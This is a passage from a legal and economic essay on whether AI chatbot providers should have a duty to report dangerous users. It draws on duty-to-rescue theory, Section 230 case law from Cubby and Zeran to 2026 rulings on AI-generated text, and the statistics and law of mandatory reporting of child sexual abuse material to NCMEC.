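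Richard Hasen made a different objection in 1995, that rescuers may one day need rescuing themselves. Let P be the probability that a person gets into a rescue situation, v the probability that they are then the victim, V the value they place on their own life, and C the cost of rescuing someone else. A duty costs them P(1 − v)C on average, because they may have to rescue somebody. If nobody helps without a duty, its absence costs them PvV. They should therefore want the duty if

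v > C / (V + C).

In Grush's example, Beth has a 1% chance of encountering an emergency on each swim, and a 20% chance of being the victim rather than the potential rescuer if one occurs. She values her life at $1 million, and a rescue would cost her $100. A duty to rescue therefore costs her 80 cents a swim on average, while the absence of a duty costs her $2,000. Hyman's findings suggest that $2,000 is far too high, because most people seem to help anyway. If 99 in 100 bystanders would save her without a duty, the duty is worth only $20 a swim to her. That still exceeds 80 cents, but it leaves much less to cover the cost of courts, police and mistaken prosecutions.

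Grush adds that a duty can be worthwhile even if most rescuers leave. By his calculation, when a rescue costs $1,000 and saves a life worth $1 million, more than 99.9% of rescuers would have to leave before the duty did more harm than good. He would still impose liability only on people who face a risk similar to the victim's, since they stand to benefit from the rule.

Harel and Jacob defend the usual exemption for omissions by arguing that shared liability weakens the incentive to help. If fifty people watch a man drown and share liability for $1 million, each owes $20,000, so each has less incentive than a lone bystander to attempt a rescue that involves effort or risk. They conclude that the law should punish an omission only when it can single out one or a few people in advance. This would explain why a lifeguard has a duty to rescue but a crowd does not. A 2011 review of the economic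 literature, *Liability for omissions in tort law*, likewise reports arguments that a duty may be efficient where the potential rescuer has a special relationship with the victim or the person causing the harm.

A legal duty to help can also discourage people from coming forward later. Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, objects to dividing bystanders into good and bad. A witness who panics and says nothing may want to help the police a few days later, but if silence was a crime, helping means confessing to it. Scordato, in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue*, also defends the American rule, while admitting that it "utterly fails" to express most people's sense of morality.

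### How far a provider resembles a bystander

Ignorance of the law would do little to limit the effect of an immunity for AI providers, because their lawyers would know about it before it took effect and could train every reviewer in a week. The lawyers would also read the exceptions, so if the immunity excluded gross negligence, they might insist that a person read each conversation before the company reported it. This would protect users from careless reports.

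A provider also makes this decision repeatedly, while most bystanders face it once or twice in a lifetime. A small fine may influence a bystander who fears the shame of a conviction, but a company can treat it as a business expense. In the earlier illustration, a report cost the provider $500 in staff time. Vermont's maximum fine of $100 for silence would still leave silence cheaper, even if the provider had full immunity and the user was certain to attack.

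The duty-to-rescue statutes would probably not cover most providers. Vermont's applies to people who know that somebody is in grave danger, and Rhode Island's to people at the scene. OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025 had read alarming conversations, but they did not know that anyone was in danger and they were nowhere near Tumbler Ridge. A provider has only the user's words to go on, so it will be wrong far more often than a bystander, who can usually see that a swimmer is drowning.

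These mistakes also harm different people. A victim whose rib is broken during a rescue was the one who needed help, and most people would accept the injury for a better chance of survival. A user whom a provider wrongly reports is harmed by an attempt to protect somebody else, which makes it harder to justify giving the provider the immunity that a passer-by has.

A provider also has a closer relationship with the user than a passer-by, who has usually never met the victim. The provider has a contract with the user, earns money from the conversations and may be the only party that has read them. On Harel and Jacob's reasoning, this makes the provider a good candidate for liability. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police, schools and mental-health services had not seen the chat logs, although OpenAI may say that they could also have prevented the shooting.

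If courts impose a duty on providers, legislators might follow the emergency-aid laws and deny immunity to anyone who already has such a duty. This would make sense only if the danger were always obvious. When a provider is unsure, immunity still affects its decision. In the earlier model, immunity lowered the reporting threshold of a provider with a duty from 0.25% to 0.05%.

Landes and Posner's warning is more persuasive for providers than for swimmers. Beth gives up something she enjoys when she changes beaches to avoid a duty to rescue, but a provider that avoids a duty by not monitoring its users also saves money. Hasen's objection does little to weaken the warning here, because a company rarely needs another company's protection, although it might if somebody used ChatGPT to plan an attack on Anthropic's offices.

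Volokh's objection that punishing people for not reporting can discourage them from coming forward later also applies to AI providers. Suppose a provider dismisses an alarming conversation in June and finds a worse one from the same user in August. If the law punished the first decision, reporting the user in August would give the police evidence of the company's own offence. A law could avoid this by protecting late reports, but providers would then have less reason to report early.

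Overdose immunity laws offer the closest parallel for a provider that fears what a report would reveal about its own product. States accept that they will sometimes learn of a crime they cannot punish, because they want people to call for help. A legislature could similarly bar plaintiffs from using a reported conversation against the provider. But nearly all overdose laws protect people who possessed drugs and leave those who supplied them open to prosecution. A company whose chatbot only received a user's threats resembles the person who possessed drugs, while one whose chatbot helped plan the attack is closer to the supplier.

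## Section 230 and platforms that moderate

In the early 1990s, companies that ran online message boards could increase their legal risk by screening what users posted. One American court excused a company that never looked at what it carried, while another held a company that screened its boards responsible for whatever it missed. Congress removed that added risk in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online hosts from most lawsuits over what their users write, whether or not the hosts moderate (remove or restrict users' material). Section 230 may not protect AI developers from lawsuits over a chatbot's replies, because it covers only other people's words.

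### Cubby and Prodigy

American law holds a newspaper responsible for a defamatory statement it prints (a false one that damages somebody's reputation) as if the newspaper had made it. A bookshop is a distributor, and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the statement. The Supreme Court justified this leniency in 1959 because a bookseller who was liable for every book would stock only the few he had inspected.

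CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism called *Rumorville*. In April 1990 the newsletter called a rival a "new start-up scam", and the rival's owners sued CompuServe. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The court's opinion in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), reproduced in *Software & Internet Law* on Wendy Seltzer's site, compares the company to a library. CompuServe won because the plaintiffs could not show that it knew or had reason to know what the newsletter contained.

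Its competitor Prodigy wanted families as customers. It published rules for its message boards, ran software that checked every post for offensive language, and gave "Board Leaders" the power to delete posts. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the brokerage sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain accepted that message boards should generally be treated like bookshops, but held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher through its "own policies, technology and staffing decisions".

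Prodigy carried 60,000 messages a day and said it could not review them all by hand. If one message in 100,000 was defamatory, that would be about 219 a year. Had Prodigy caught 95% of them, it would have been liable for the other 11, while a host that reviewed nothing could have carried all 219 without liability until someone complained. Prodigy's software screened for offensive language, so it would not have caught the posts about Stratton Oakmont, since an accusation of securities fraud need not contain any.

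Ain dismissed the fear that his ruling would drive hosts to give up control of their boards. He reasoned that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough to cover the extra liability. That might work for defamation on a family service, where the customers who pay for screening also benefit from it, but it works much less well when screening protects strangers, who pay the host nothing.

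Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). By then Congress was considering a bill that would make the ruling irrelevant.

### The two protections

Section 230, which the U.S. Code titles *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, contains two protections. Under subsection (c)(1), nobody may treat the provider of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*, this protection requires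 that the defendant run an interactive computer service, that the claim treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information come from somebody else.

Subsection (c)(2)(A) protects a provider that voluntarily and "in good faith" restricts access to material it regards as obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". This applies even if the Constitution protects the material. Congress put both (c)(1) and (c)(2) under the heading "Good Samaritan", though only (c)(2) resembles the laws that protect people who give first aid.

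Subsection (c)(1) did more than (c)(2) to reverse the Prodigy ruling. Stratton Oakmont sued over messages that Prodigy had left up, so (c)(2), which covers complaints from users whose posts the host took down, would not have helped Prodigy. Courts have since applied (c)(1) to many removals as well, which spares hosts from having to prove good faith.

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain sex trafficking claims.

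### Zeran and the host that does little

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call the Seattle home of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more posts appeared over the next four days. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. After an Oklahoma City radio station read out the first post, he received many death threats too.

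Zeran argued that once he had complained, AOL had a duty to remove the posts promptly, tell its subscribers they were false and screen for new ones. A federal appeals court rejected all three claims in 1997. Zeran wanted the court to treat AOL as a distributor, liable for posts it knew about, but the court thought this would defeat the purpose of Section 230.

The court's reasoning closely matches the earlier model of reporting. A host that receives a complaint must quickly investigate the facts and make a legal judgement. If it can be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it will remove the post whether or not the complaint is justified. Suppose a post earns the host 10 cents and leaving up a defamatory one costs it $10,000 on average. The host would then remove anything with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being defamatory. The court added that hosts would stop screening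 posts, because screening would make them aware of more bad posts and so create more liability.

The Prodigy case shows why the first danger is serious. Stratton Oakmont's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. If a host had deleted accusations against the firm as soon as the firm complained, investors would have lost a useful warning.

The argument is much weaker on Zeran's own facts. One call to the number in the advertisement would have exposed the hoax, so AOL did not have to make a difficult judgement about whether a brokerage was honest. Zeran also said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify who posted it. The court's rule still gave AOL the same protection as a host that had taken the posts down within minutes.

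In the terms of the model, Section 230 brought liability for both mistakes close to zero. A host could moderate safely but had no legal reason to do so. Advertisers, users and employees could still press it to act, and the large platforms do remove a great deal, but those pressures are weakest on sites whose users come for the abuse.

### Should hosts have to earn immunity?

Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes made this criticism in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017). They argued that courts had extended a law meant for Good Samaritans to "Bad Samaritans", including sites that encourage harassment or knowingly tolerate it. They proposed keeping (c)(1)'s protection only for hosts that take reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses of their services. The steps required would depend on the service, so a large social network would have to do more than a small blog.

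Hosts should remove fewer posts unnecessarily under a reasonable-steps condition than under the rule Zeran wanted. Immunity would depend on the host's whole system, so a host with a good complaints process could leave a disputed post up, or even miss a bad one, without losing its immunity. But nobody knows in advance what a jury will find reasonable, and Calfee and Craswell showed that this kind of uncertainty can make companies too cautious as well as not cautious enough. A small host might also remove a post to avoid the cost of proving that its system was good enough.

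Britain adopted a conditional defence to defamation in 1996. The defendant must not be the statement's author, editor or publisher, must have taken "reasonable care", and must have had no reason to believe that it was contributing to a defamatory publication. In *Godfrey v Demon*, an English case that quotes these conditions, an internet company left a posting up after a complaint and lost the defence for the period that followed. Zeran would probably have had a good claim under the same law, but the knowledge condition also means that a host that receives a complaint can keep its defence only by deleting the post or being confident that it is lawful.

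Senator Mark Warner's narrower proposal, *Section 230 as a redline*, would remove (c)(1) protection when a company has accepted payment to carry speech, or has created or funded any of it. The company would also have to prove that it qualified for protection. The change would reach a host that profited from a fraudulent advertisement but not one that carelessly ignored a free post, so Zeran's suit would still fail.

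Copyright law offers the best evidence of how hosts behave when their protection from liability has conditions. Because Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, Congress created a separate safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A host avoids damages for its users' infringements if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a proper complaint from the copyright owner. The Act also protects the host from liability to the user for removing the material in good faith. If the user objects, the host must generally restore the material unless the owner sues.

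*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a random sample from more than 100 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 30% were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the material was plainly not the work that the sender claimed to own. The 30% figure doesn't measure wrongful removals, because some of those requests may have been valid and Google rejects some of them. A host with fewer lawyers has little reason to check requests as carefully, since it keeps its immunity by complying and risks losing it by refusing.

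AI providers would probably be slower to report users to the police than hosts are to act on copyright complaints. Deleting a link with software costs almost nothing, whereas a police report takes staff time and may annoy a paying customer. Mistaken reports do much more harm than mistaken deletions, however, because a user can ask for a lost video back but cannot undo being questioned by police at gunpoint.

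### Who provides a chatbot's words?

The user's messages in a chatbot conversation are plainly information from someone other than the developer. The replies are harder to classify, because the model produces new sentences from the user's prompt and from patterns it learned in other people's writing.

On the natural reading of the statute, the provider is at least partly responsible for creating those sentences and therefore loses the protection of (c)(1). Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect AI output, according to Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. A provider could reply that a model only rearranges material from others, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a website. That argument is plausible when a chatbot repeats a passage word for word, but hard to accept when it invents an accusation that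 no user or website made. A Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overview did this by falsely telling customers that the state attorney general had sued the company, according to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*.

Two rulings from March 2026 show how much authorship matters under Section 230. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, issued both on the same day, in lawsuits that victims of investment fraud had brought against Meta over scam advertisements on its platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tool to create some of the text and images. Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because the words were "still the creation of Meta" even though the scammers had inspired them. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and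 Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway when Seeborg dismissed their case in June, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, this was really a securities case, which federal law barred the plaintiffs from bringing under state law. The ruling on AI text is still the clearest of its kind, but it came from a single trial judge who assumed that the complaint was true, in a case that is now over.

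*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is weaker evidence about Section 230 than it looks, because the case settled before the court ruled on that law. Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, reports that the judge rejected the companies' claims of Section 230 immunity. But Character.AI had not used that defence, according to an interview in Fortune (2025), and the speaker took this as a sign that the company doubted it would work. The main rulings Rinkerman lists concern other questions, such as whether the chatbot app can be a product under product liability law.

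Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design, regardless of who wrote the content. In the opinion reproduced in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to pursue claims over Instagram's effects on children. Massachusetts lets a company that loses a Section 230 argument appeal immediately, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *California v. Meta* in August 2026 that such a company must wait. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that both large and small services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits. A chatbot provider in California may therefore have to pay for years of litigation before it learns whether it was protected, and many would rather settle.

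Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding generative AI from Section 230, as Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023. That would largely confirm what Cox and Seeborg think the law already provides.

### Lawsuits for failing to warn

A claim that a provider should have called the police is different because it concerns the user's messages, which come from someone else. The provider can therefore satisfy that part of the test. The remaining question is whether the claim treats the provider as the publisher of those messages.

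The Ninth Circuit considered a similar claim in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). Internet Brands owned Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men used the site to find a woman, lured her to a fake audition, and drugged and raped her. She alleged that the company already knew what the men were doing but had not warned users. The court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because Internet Brands could have posted a warning without removing or editing users' posts, and it had learned about the men from outside the site, not by monitoring those posts.

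The first reason applies well to chatbots. A provider can call the police without changing the conversation, and it never published the user's messages. The second reason does not apply well, because a chatbot provider normally learns of the danger from the messages themselves. OpenAI could argue that a duty to act on them is a duty to police its users' speech. That argument seems weak where employees had already read the conversation, as in the Tumbler Ridge suits, but it is stronger against a plaintiff who says the company should have been reading everyone's conversations.

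The suit over the Florida State University shooting combines the two kinds of claim. The widow alleges that ChatGPT alerted nobody and, as PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports, that it helped the gunman plan the attack. Her lawyers expected OpenAI to invoke Section 230, so their complaint, Brown reports, argues that OpenAI is itself an information content provider and that ChatGPT actively participates in conversations rather than passively storing other people's information.

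OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct. The First Amendment defence is in tension with Section 230. To win under (c)(1), OpenAI would have to show that ChatGPT's replies were somebody else's information, but the replies look more like the company's protected speech if they are its own.

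Even if Section 230 does not apply, the widow still has to show that OpenAI owed her husband a duty. *Internet Brands* removed a defence but did not create a duty to warn. *Bouck* may help her more. Seeborg held that the fraud victims did not need to show a special relationship with Meta, because they had alleged that it did more than "sit idle" while the scammers operated. Meta lost its Section 230 defence because of AI-written text, and the same text led Seeborg to treat its alleged omission as an act. If other courts follow him, plaintiffs will have good reason to base their cases on what a chatbot wrote, even when their main grievance is that nobody called the police.

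### Intervening without Section 230

A provider that loses protection under (c)(1) may keep some under (c)(2), which covers restrictions on "material" and does not require that the material come from another person. A provider could therefore rely on (c)(2) when its chatbot refuses to describe how to build a bomb, and probably when it ends a violent conversation. Banning a user is slightly harder to defend because the ban also blocks innocent answers, but a company that acted in good faith to cut off violent material would have a respectable argument.

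Subsection (c)(2) does not protect a report to the police, because a report does not restrict anyone's access to anything. Section 230 also expressly leaves communications privacy law unchanged, so a provider cannot use the Good Samaritan provision to defend a disclosure that the Stored Communications Act forbids. Section 230 thus protects the ban that OpenAI imposed in June 2025 better than it would have protected a call to the police.

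Monitoring can increase a company's liability, much as moderation did for Prodigy. Meta told Judge Seeborg that software, not a person, had reviewed the scam advertisements. He called this "confounding" and did not accept that Meta could plead ignorance by leaving the review to a program. Eric Goldman's blog objects that the judge skipped the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. If other courts follow Seeborg, a plaintiff could argue that an AI provider knew about every conversation its classifiers flagged, even those no employee opened.

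Monitoring a chatbot's own replies should usually save the developer money, even if it increases the liability for each harmful reply that gets through. Suppose it prevents 80% of harmful replies but triples the expected liability for each of the rest, because plaintiffs can show the jury the ignored alerts. Total expected liability falls by 40%. Liability per remaining reply would have to rise more than fivefold before monitoring increased the total, excluding the cost of monitoring itself. CompuServe had no such incentive to screen, because it was not liable for defamatory statements it did not know about.

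A user's threats against a stranger are closer to the newsletter that CompuServe carried. The provider did not write them, and it may owe the stranger nothing if it never notices them. Losing Section 230 therefore gives a provider a strong reason to control what its chatbot writes but a much weaker one to look for dangerous users. The alerts it would need to find those users may also be the best evidence against it.

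## Reporting child sexual abuse material online

American law already requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it, much like the duty the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI had to report a threat of violence. Companies filed about 21.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But no company has to look for the material, so the number of reports depends largely on which companies choose to look. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 filed reports in 2025, and five of those filed over three quarters of the total.

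### What the law requires

18 U.S.C. 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report when it has actual knowledge of facts that indicate an "apparent violation" of the federal laws on CSAM. The provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. NCMEC passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. In May 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, the use of the internet to draw a child into sexual activity.

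If the facts suggest only that someone is planning or about to commit a CSAM offence, the provider may report but does not have to. OpenAI's policy on violence is almost the opposite, since OpenAI promises to report only when the danger is still to come. The lack of a duty to report planned offences matters less for enticement, because an adult who has tried to lure a child has usually committed the offence already.

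The law requires little information in the report. The provider must give its own contact details and the facts that triggered the duty to report. It has "sole discretion" over whether to include the user's name, email address or location, the image, or the conversation around it. In a request to NCMEC for data on the problem, Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quotes it as writing that "there are no legal requirements" on what information a report must include. That is slightly overstated, but a company could apparently comply by reporting only that it had found an illegal image. It must also keep what it reported for a year so that the police can obtain it later.

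The REPORT Act raised the maximum fines for failing to report, as the amendment notes to the U.S. Code show.

| Failure to report | Before May 2024 | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1 million |

Only a "knowing and willful" failure counts, so a company pays nothing if a reviewer honestly misjudges an image.

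A company that reports a user faces little legal risk from that user. Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for providers or domain name registrars*, bars civil claims and criminal charges that arise from reporting or preserving the material. The exceptions cover intentional misconduct, actual malice, reckless disregard of a risk of physical injury, and acting for an unrelated purpose, but not ordinary carelessness. The statute combines a duty with immunity, as the Kansas law on phone locations does.

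Companies seem to respond strongly to the duty. They could always have reported child sex trafficking voluntarily, but NCMEC received only 5,976 reports of it in the first half of 2024. In the first half of 2025, with the duty in force, it received 62,891, according to NCMEC's *Spike in Online Crimes Against Children a Wake Up Call*. The higher fines may explain part of the increase.

By contrast, total reports from Google, Microsoft, Discord and X fell sharply after the Act passed, according to Senator Blackburn's office (2025). Larger fines for failing to report known material give a company a reason to look for less of it. But a company can also avoid the fines by reporting everything it finds, and wider encryption or fewer duplicate reports could also explain the fall.

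### Why nobody has to search

Subsection (f) of section 2258A, headed "Protection of Privacy", also protects prosecutions by stating that a provider need not monitor its users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means that police need a warrant. It does not restrict private companies, so Google may scan its customers' files and hand over what it finds. If the government forces a company to search, however, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The scan would then be a warrantless search of every customer. Judges could exclude the images from trial, along with any evidence they led to, so requiring companies to scan could let some offenders go free.

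Yahoo's Sean Zadig raised this objection to compulsory reports about violent threats, but it applies much more strongly to compulsory searches. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, described Google's scanning as voluntary even though Google must report whatever it discovers. A tipline for violent threats could probably rely on the same distinction between voluntary searches and compulsory reports.

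The problem can also arise after the company reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software stopped an email because one of its four attachments matched a known image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened all four. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental body or at least the government's agent, and that opening the email was a search that went beyond AOL's.

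The Fourth Circuit applied similar reasoning to the police in *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026. Google's software had flagged 156 files in Nico Lowers's Google Drive account. A Google employee and an NCMEC employee looked at the same 31 files, but police in Virginia then opened at least three others without a warrant, according to *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026). Judge Thacker compared the account to a filing cabinet and held that Lowers could expect privacy in it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not accept that Google's terms, which warn users about scanning, had ended that privacy. Lowers still lost because the court thought the evidence from a later interview and phone search, both of which he had agreed to, was too remote from the unlawful search to exclude.

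Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit held in *United States v. Brillhart* that an automatic match with a known image counts as a private search, which can allow the police to open the file without a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree, but the Second, Fourth and Ninth do not (*CA11*, 2026). In the last three circuits, a company can save the police a warrant application by having an employee look at each file before reporting it. The company pays for this review, and the law gives it nothing in return.

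### Apple's choice not to scan

Because the duty to report depends on actual knowledge, a company can limit what it must report by not looking for the material. In 2023 Apple filed 267 reports, Google 1.47 million and Meta 30.6 million, according to the West Virginia Attorney General. Meta's count fell to nearly 11 million in 2025, after it began encrypting Messenger by default and NCMEC allowed companies to combine reports about the same viral image.

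These numbers don't measure how much illegal material each company carries. People use Facebook to share things and iCloud mostly to store their own files. Amazon Photos is a closer match for iCloud because it also stores customers' pictures, but Amazon scans them. Amazon says the service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. It would be surprising if Apple, with its many iPhone users, had so much less to find.

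Apple developed a matching tool, NeuralHash, to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material as they were uploaded to iCloud, but dropped the plan after privacy advocates objected. It now lets customers turn on end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photographs.

In *Amy v. Apple*, victims whose abuse images circulate online sued Apple in California for up to $32.8 billion, according to Cult of Mac. They argued that iCloud was defective because Apple had not adopted the detection tools its competitors use. Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case under Section 230 on 13 July 2026. She reasoned that detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) requires reviewing what users store, so a duty to install a detection tool would treat Apple as a publisher. The plaintiffs had internal messages suggesting that Apple knew people used iCloud for CSAM, but Wise held that such general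 knowledge made no difference. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Apple could not have breached its duty to report material it never identified.

Wise was unhappy with the result. She wrote that if lawmakers want companies like Apple to deal with the problem, "they must require it under the law". But a law that required scanning would conflict with the Fourth Amendment. Goldman also objects to such a law, arguing that a tool built to search private files for one kind of image would attract governments that want to search for others. He expects the case to go to the Ninth Circuit.

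West Virginia is making a similar claim in its own courts, accusing Apple of negligent design, creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about its efforts to detect CSAM. Apple tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that it acts under a federal officer when it reports to NCMEC. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia rejected this argument in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), because obeying a law is not the same as doing the government's work. Had Apple won, defendants in CSAM cases might have cited the ruling as evidence that companies search on the government's behalf, although the legal tests differ. Apple has given notice of an appeal, according to WOAY's *Federal judge rules that West Virginia’s lawsuit against Apple will remain*.

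Two of the state's complaints may fare better under Section 230 than the victims' did. The first, that Apple misled consumers, concerns Apple's own statements rather than its users' files. The second is that Apple's apps lack built-in tools for reporting CSAM. In *Doe v. Twitter*, the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim about defective reporting tools because a company can repair them without monitoring anyone. Better tools would also give Apple actual knowledge of more CSAM, and so more reports to file.

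If the state won an order that forced Apple to scan, though, a defendant could argue that West Virginia had compelled the search.

### What AI providers report

OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The company has said it reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads. It attributed the increase to more users, more features that accept images, and greater capacity to review what it finds. Much of the rise probably reflects better detection, because abuse of ChatGPT may well have grown but is unlikely to have grown 79-fold in a year.

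Amazon reported far more, but almost all of its reports were wrong. The company scans public web data for known CSAM before using the data to train its AI models. In 2025, its Amazon AI Services account reported 1,098,047 possible finds. Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that employees had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250. The company retracted the other 1,093,671.

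Hardly anyone outside Amazon understood these reports at the time. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which Amazon had ticked. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported a flood of AI-generated abuse images, citing 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. About 380,000 of them came from Amazon, which later said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blamed both NCMEC, which had known for at least a year that companies used the box to mean different things, and Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences.

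The dispute over what Amazon could have disclosed is more serious. NCMEC said the police could not act on any of the reports because none gave a location or a suspect. Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack such details because the data came from third parties (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). That explains why it had no users to name. But after reviewing the files, Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for confirmed images. Sharing them sooner could have helped get the images removed months earlier. A NCMEC official said in MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material* that other companies that scanned training data made only "a handful of reports" and gave more detail.

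Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanner to be over-inclusive to avoid missing anything. Under the earlier model, that choice cost little. Because the company has immunity for false reports, D is close to zero and the threshold is c / S. If an automated report costs 10 cents, reporting a file with a 1 in 250 chance of being CSAM makes sense when missing a real one would cost the company more than $25. The law probably did not require most of these reports, because an unreliable match is hardly actual knowledge, but a cautious lawyer would see little reason to withhold them.

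Amazon could have checked the files before reporting them. At ten seconds a file, this would have taken about 3,050 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's working time. If each false report took somebody at NCMEC or a police force one minute, the total would be about 18,000 hours. Many reports probably took much less than a minute, since they contained almost nothing to read.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 that involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. The breakdown in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) suggests that this description is rather broad. Only about 7,000 reports concerned users who generated or possessed such material. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to create it by uploading a file with a written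 prompt, and 145,000 concerned users who had AI "engage with or alter" a CSAM file without a written prompt. A further 133,000 AI-related reports contained too little information to classify.

### What reaches the police

NCMEC's complaints to Grassley covered eight companies that together filed 81% of the reports it received in 2025.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Problem NCMEC described |
|---|---|---|
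| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Over 80% unusable, among those on which police gave feedback |
| Discord | 490,000 | Chats without account or location details; reports of adult pornography and gore |
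| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% unusable as first submitted |
| Grindr | 111,000 | A location in only 4% of reports |
| Roblox | 65,000 | Failure to identify the child in reports about chats |

Some of these companies report too much, others give the police too little information, and Discord did both. Police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). Meta's figures suggest that extending the reporting duty in 2024 produced many reports about enticement and trafficking but did not make them good enough to use.

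NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports in 2025, roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), found that police struggled to pick out such reports because of the volume and because companies left important fields blank. A report that would lead police to a child being abused at home could look as unpromising as one that would lead them to someone who had forwarded a tasteless meme. The study also found that companies often failed to say whether an employee had viewed a file, which could leave officers waiting for a warrant to open it.

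Public pressure improved the reports without a change in the law. Grassley wrote to all eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC told him that each had "significantly" improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes. Amazon began having people check material it found on the public web before reporting it, Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for 54,000 more, and Snapchat began including more of the surrounding chat.

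Grassley probably deserves some of the credit, but not all. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had already resubmitted its earlier reports after NCMEC complained to its sister company X Corp. Bloomberg had embarrassed Amazon with an investigation in January. Companies alone still decide what to include in their reports, so the improvements depend on their continuing to care what a senator thinks.

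### When a report is wrong

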